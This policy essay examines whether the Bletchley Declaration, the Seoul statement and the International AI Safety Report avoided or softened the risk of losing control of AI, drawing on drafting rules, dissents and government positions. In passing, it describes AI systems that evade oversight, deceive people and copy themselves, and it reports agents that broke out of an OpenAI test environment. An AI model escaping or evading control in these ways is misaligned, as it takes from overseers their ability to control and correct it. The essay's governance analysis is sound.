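Texts that need everyone's agreement tend to be mild even when nobody has anything to hide. Suppose each of the 29 parties at Bletchley had a 95% chance of accepting a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all 29 would accept it is 0.95^29, or about 23%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 75%. Governments influence one another, so the real odds would differ, but a host who needs every signature has good reason to choose wording that no party is likely to reject.

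The number of parties cannot be the whole explanation. The Seoul ministerial statement had 28 parties, one fewer than the Bletchley Declaration, yet it covered systems that evade human oversight, deceive people and copy themselves.

### Who decides what the Report says

Avoidance should be easiest to see in the International AI Safety Report, because no government has to approve it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first editions. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Each nation present at Bletchley and the United Nations could nominate one person to the advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts.

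The Chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. A nominee therefore cannot force the removal of a sentence. Governments have much more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

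According to the UK government (2025), the Chair and the panel of nominees agreed on the Report's rules together. One rule is that the Report stays neutral on policy and makes no recommendations. The writers therefore could not have proposed a pause in frontier development, an option raised at one Bletchley roundtable, even if all of them had wanted one. Some of the Report's apparent lack of alarm may come from this rule. The rule is a compromise of a sort, but about what kind of document the Report should be, not about any one danger.

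In The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Stephen Casper, one of the report's writers, said that the organisers had deliberately arranged the process so that writers did not have to accept feedback from governments or companies. One prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph but could not get it changed. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, said that the writers' contracts were with Mila, Bengio's research institute, and that the British secretariat handled only delivery.

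Casper also said that writers did have to take in feedback from some of the report's "chairs and members and advisors". If "members" included the government nominees, they had more influence than the written rules give them. But this was a passing remark in a long conversation, and "members" could equally have meant members of the writing team.

In a note at the end of the interim report, the first edition, Bengio explained that the team had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The January 2025 edition had industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and OpenAI joined the list in 2026. Loss of control had its own section in every edition, so there was no obvious cut once companies could comment, though they may have influenced the wording.

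### Ireland's dissent

Only one of the 32 panel members recorded a differing view in the interim edition. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who worked for the national research funder, found the tone "excessively negative". He argued that the language could suggest the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

A second note contained a request for more on how generative AI affects information, education and democratic processes, and on the range of regulations that might help. Seoighe also wanted future editions to cover human rights assessments done before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

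Seoighe did not mention loss of control in either note, but following both would have made the subject less prominent, because one was a request for a less frightening report and the other a request for more about other subjects. The notes are the clearest documented case of a government's nominee pressing the writers in that direction, but they are poor evidence of avoidance, since Seoighe objected openly and gave reasons.

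The requests had little lasting effect on the structure. No later edition has a risk section on education, democracy or human rights, although Bengio expanded the coverage of the global AI divide and the environment in 2025, as the interim note had promised. The contents pages of the two full editions list no appendix of differing views. Members may have been satisfied, or they may have decided that an appendix was not worth the effort.

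### Why the United States is missing

The United States was on Bengio's panel for two years. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was its nominee in May 2024 and again in the January 2025 edition. The panel list updated on 4 July 2025, under a new administration, named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department, in his place. An October 2025 update to the Report still referred to 30 countries. The February 2026 edition names 29, and the United States is the only country no longer listed.

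Bengio confirmed at the launch that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so it is unclear whether the US government disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international bodies.

There is good evidence of a wider US withdrawal. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its own scientific panel on AI, with only Paraguay and the United States against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that American diplomats had asked for a recorded vote and objected strongly to the panel's existence.

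The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month that it declined to support the Report, so withdrawal does not fully explain its decision. The declaration is nonbinding and focuses on access, growth and skills, whereas most of the Report is about dangers. This suggests that the Report's content mattered, but it does not show that loss of control was the problem. A government that wants to promote AI could object just as much to the sections on cyberattacks or jobs.

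The departure is also evidence against the idea that the Report was softened to keep governments' support. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, saw drafts, commented on them and left. Either it did not get the changes it wanted or no change would have persuaded it to stay.

### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The stated aim of the narrower 2026 edition was to complement the UN panel, and Bengio wrote in a foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. Bengio and colleagues also justified leaving wider concerns such as fairness and privacy to others by citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had separated those concerns from the risks of frontier AI.

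The idea of dividing the work is older than the UN panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed two tracks, one of them a UN-led process on broad questions about AI. Two of its co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Also in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that the UK-led report already had a narrow scope and few stakeholders by design, while the UN was moving towards its own process.

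The timing, however, left a five-month gap in which neither body had a current assessment of bias, privacy or the environment. The UN panel's members began their terms in February 2026, the month the narrower Report appeared, and published nothing until July.

A more political explanation is possible. Britain, which supplies part of the Report's secretariat, took bias out of its own AI institute's remit in February 2025, the month in which the advisers began planning the new edition. The new edition then dropped bias too. No one involved has said the decisions were connected, and the rules let Bengio decide the scope. If politics did play a part, it favoured loss of control, which kept its section while six other topics lost theirs.

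### What the large powers say on their own

If the large powers speak freely about losing control of AI outside negotiations, it is harder to believe that one of them blocked stronger wording at Bletchley. Britain clearly spoke freely about it, since its own papers had made loss of control one of the summit's two subjects.

The American position in 2023 was more mixed. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris accepted the dangers of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons but argued that other harms could feel existential too, such as an elderly person losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The speech suggests that the United States wanted present harms in the declaration, which has a passage on them, but not that it wanted the danger of losing control left out. Six months later, the American government accepted the Seoul wording on systems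 that evade oversight.

Most of the evidence about Chinese views suggests that China did not object to more exact wording at Bletchley. China is still the obvious candidate, because it signed the loose Bletchley text and is not among the countries listed in the more exact one from Seoul. But Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the Bletchley summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity" than the declaration contained. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that China's top leaders were "increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risk" and repeatedly praised the summit. This evidence is limited, because the academics did not speak for their government and "catastrophic risk" can mean an engineered pathogen as easily as a system nobody can stop.

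Chinese officials were also willing to put AI risks in writing. China Daily reported that the 2026 edition highlighted the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in 2025, for its guidance on categorising and countering risks. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

It is unclear whether China stayed out of the Seoul statement because of its wording. China's relations with the hosts were a factor from the beginning. Fortune quoted Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, saying before the summit that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions meant for like-minded countries. China may therefore be missing from the Seoul list for reasons unrelated to the text. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the list.

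Even a government that worries about losing control of AI may prefer vague wording in a joint text, because that wording can later turn up in places its signatories did not choose. EU lawmakers, for example, copied the Bletchley phrase about control into the AI Act. An official who expects this would weigh a sentence in a declaration much more carefully than one in a speech. This caution is closer to bargaining than to avoidance, and it would leave no identifiable objector.

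Since 2025 the American government's reluctance to restrict AI has not depended on objections from its negotiating partners. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reported. In September Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", though he also asked companies that month to police themselves. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted that the American position contrasted even with Xi Jinping's.

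This is open opposition to restrictions and to a global framework. It would count as avoidance only if the officials privately believed that loss of control was a serious danger and hid that view. Nothing they have said in public shows that they hold it.

### The case for avoidance

Some of the official wording does look evasive. The declaration's phrase "issues of control" is loose, and it does not mention systems that act to increase their own influence, though the British discussion paper had described such systems only days earlier. The Report's heading for the risk, "malfunctions", also sounds mild.

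Officials also had motives to play the danger down. A minister who wants voters to use AI and companies to invest in it gains little by telling them that it might escape human control. Seoighe's complaint about tone shows that at least one nominee worried about how policymakers would react. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary on the Bletchley summit from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warns that noisy coverage of "overhyped security fears" could turn the public against useful inventions.

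The forewords to the Report offer a small test, because ministers can write them without other governments' agreement. Six ministers have signed one. Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea, in the interim edition, mentioned the possibility of "autonomous systems exceeding human control". The other five, three from Britain and one each from France and India, did not mention this danger.

The apparent pattern is mainly evidence that ministers prefer general terms, because most of the five named no specific danger in their forewords. Michelle Donelan wrote of "downside risks and harms" in 2024, and Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle wrote about opportunity and trust in their joint foreword in 2025. Only the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed particular concerns (labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power), and he did not mention loss of control.

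Bengio speaks more strongly as an individual than as Chair. At the 2026 launch, he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that nobody could be "in total denial" about them any longer. When asked whether researchers would solve alignment before AI transforms society, he answered "I really don't know", and the interviewer noted that he was giving his opinion as a researcher, not as Chair.

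Bengio's own views are stronger than the Report's, but he doesn't appear to be hiding them, since he states them publicly and has repeated them to the UN Security Council. The Report has to describe what a divided field thinks, and its rules require the writers to present disagreement objectively. Clare and Casper searched the 2026 edition for words such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "debate" and found 283 in about 150 pages. The hedging affects every risk, not just loss of control.

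### The case against it

In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak described the loss of control over a "superintelligence" as an unlikely but extreme case with very serious consequences. Sunak also told people not to lose sleep over it and said that some experts thought it would never happen. This reassurance could be read as playing the danger down, but a prime minister who wanted to avoid the subject could have left it out of the speech. The summit that followed also gave loss of control its own roundtable.

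The Report is similar. In the interim edition, Bengio mentioned loss of control in the highlights of the summary and again in the conclusion, which lists "humanity losing control" among the worst outcomes, alongside large-scale unemployment and terrorism. Writing of the first full edition finished on 5 December 2024, and in the following weeks OpenAI released early results for a model called o3. Before publication, Bengio added a note that the results were relevant to several risks, including loss of control. In the 2026 edition, the first key point of the section on loss of control mentions human extinction.

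The label "malfunction" is also less suspicious than it looks, because the writers took over an existing scheme. Clare told the podcast that the three groups are "a pretty common framework in AI risk management". Clare mentioned loss of control alongside everyday reliability problems, but described it as "much more severe failures" and the more catastrophic scenario. Clare said the section concentrates on separate abilities, such as recognising a test, because the risk is complex and "fraught", and breaking it into parts gave the writers something they could find evidence about. A sceptic might say that this makes a frightening scenario sound technical, but it also makes the scenario possible to check.

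If governments are avoiding a subject, it is more likely to be the concentration of power than loss of control. Bengio complained to Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies, or to help politicians tighten their hold against opponents. Governments have more reason to avoid the second of these dangers than loss of control, because they are its source, while a runaway system threatens them all. The 2026 edition has no section on the concentration of power, and the summit texts treat it, at most, as a question of fair competition between companies. This is a suspicion based on motive, and the evidence for it is no better than the evidence that officials avoided loss of control.

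### Critics who thought Bletchley said too much

Many critics of the first summit believed that officials were exaggerating loss of control and similar dangers. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, argues that the agenda made the summit's other weaknesses worse. Slow British visas and travel costs already made it hard for people from poorer countries to take part in such meetings. The commentary adds that debate about governing AI had "shifted sharply" towards existential or catastrophic risk since the release of ChatGPT, partly because of the influence of American technology companies.

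Some evidence supports the claim that company people raised the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that a well-regarded private-sector delegate had told the summit to expect systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 to pose a risk of "rogue behaviors", which humans might struggle to control. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment did so in 2026, within that period. The delegate's employer is not a good reason to dismiss the forecast, since a forecast can be right even if it serves a company's interests.

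The critics had a stronger case about which risks got attention than about accuracy. Officials chose to spend their two days on dangers that had not yet happened, and left discrimination and job losses to other forums. The hosts replied that those forums already existed, which was reasonable for discrimination law in rich countries but less so for governments with few seats in bodies such as the OECD. The Paris and New Delhi summits gave these subjects far more attention, which suggests that the complaint was widely shared.

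The complaints about too much alarm and too little alarm are partly about different texts. Critics of alarmism had in mind the British agenda and publicity, which did concentrate on extreme risks. Those who suspect avoidance are more likely to quote the declaration, which 29 parties had to accept. Bargaining would explain the shift from a blunt agenda to a mild joint text, whereas a host who wanted to keep quiet would have been unlikely to set a blunt agenda.

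### What the negotiators have said

Testimony about the drafting is scarce. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's personal representative, has come closest to giving a negotiator's account. The introduction to his ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*, mentions "surprising commonalities" in China's perspectives on AI safety. This fits the other evidence that Beijing was not hostile to the subject, but it does not show who chose the words "issues of control" or whether anyone proposed stronger ones. The roundtable summaries do not show this either, because they do not attribute views to delegations.

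Negotiations over the UN panel are better documented, with the vague wording, the disagreement and its subject all on record. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that governments could not agree on a full set of principles for how the panel should work and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. They also refused to let the UN's office for digital technologies run the panel's secretariat, and split the task among several UN bodies instead.

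For Bletchley, only the vague wording is on record, so the reason for it has to be inferred. The evidence for bargaining is the rule of unanimity, the contrast with Britain's own papers, and the sharper text that a slightly different group accepted in Seoul. The case for deliberate avoidance would rest on the wording itself and on what officials stood to gain, but those same officials had been talking about the danger in public, which counts against it.
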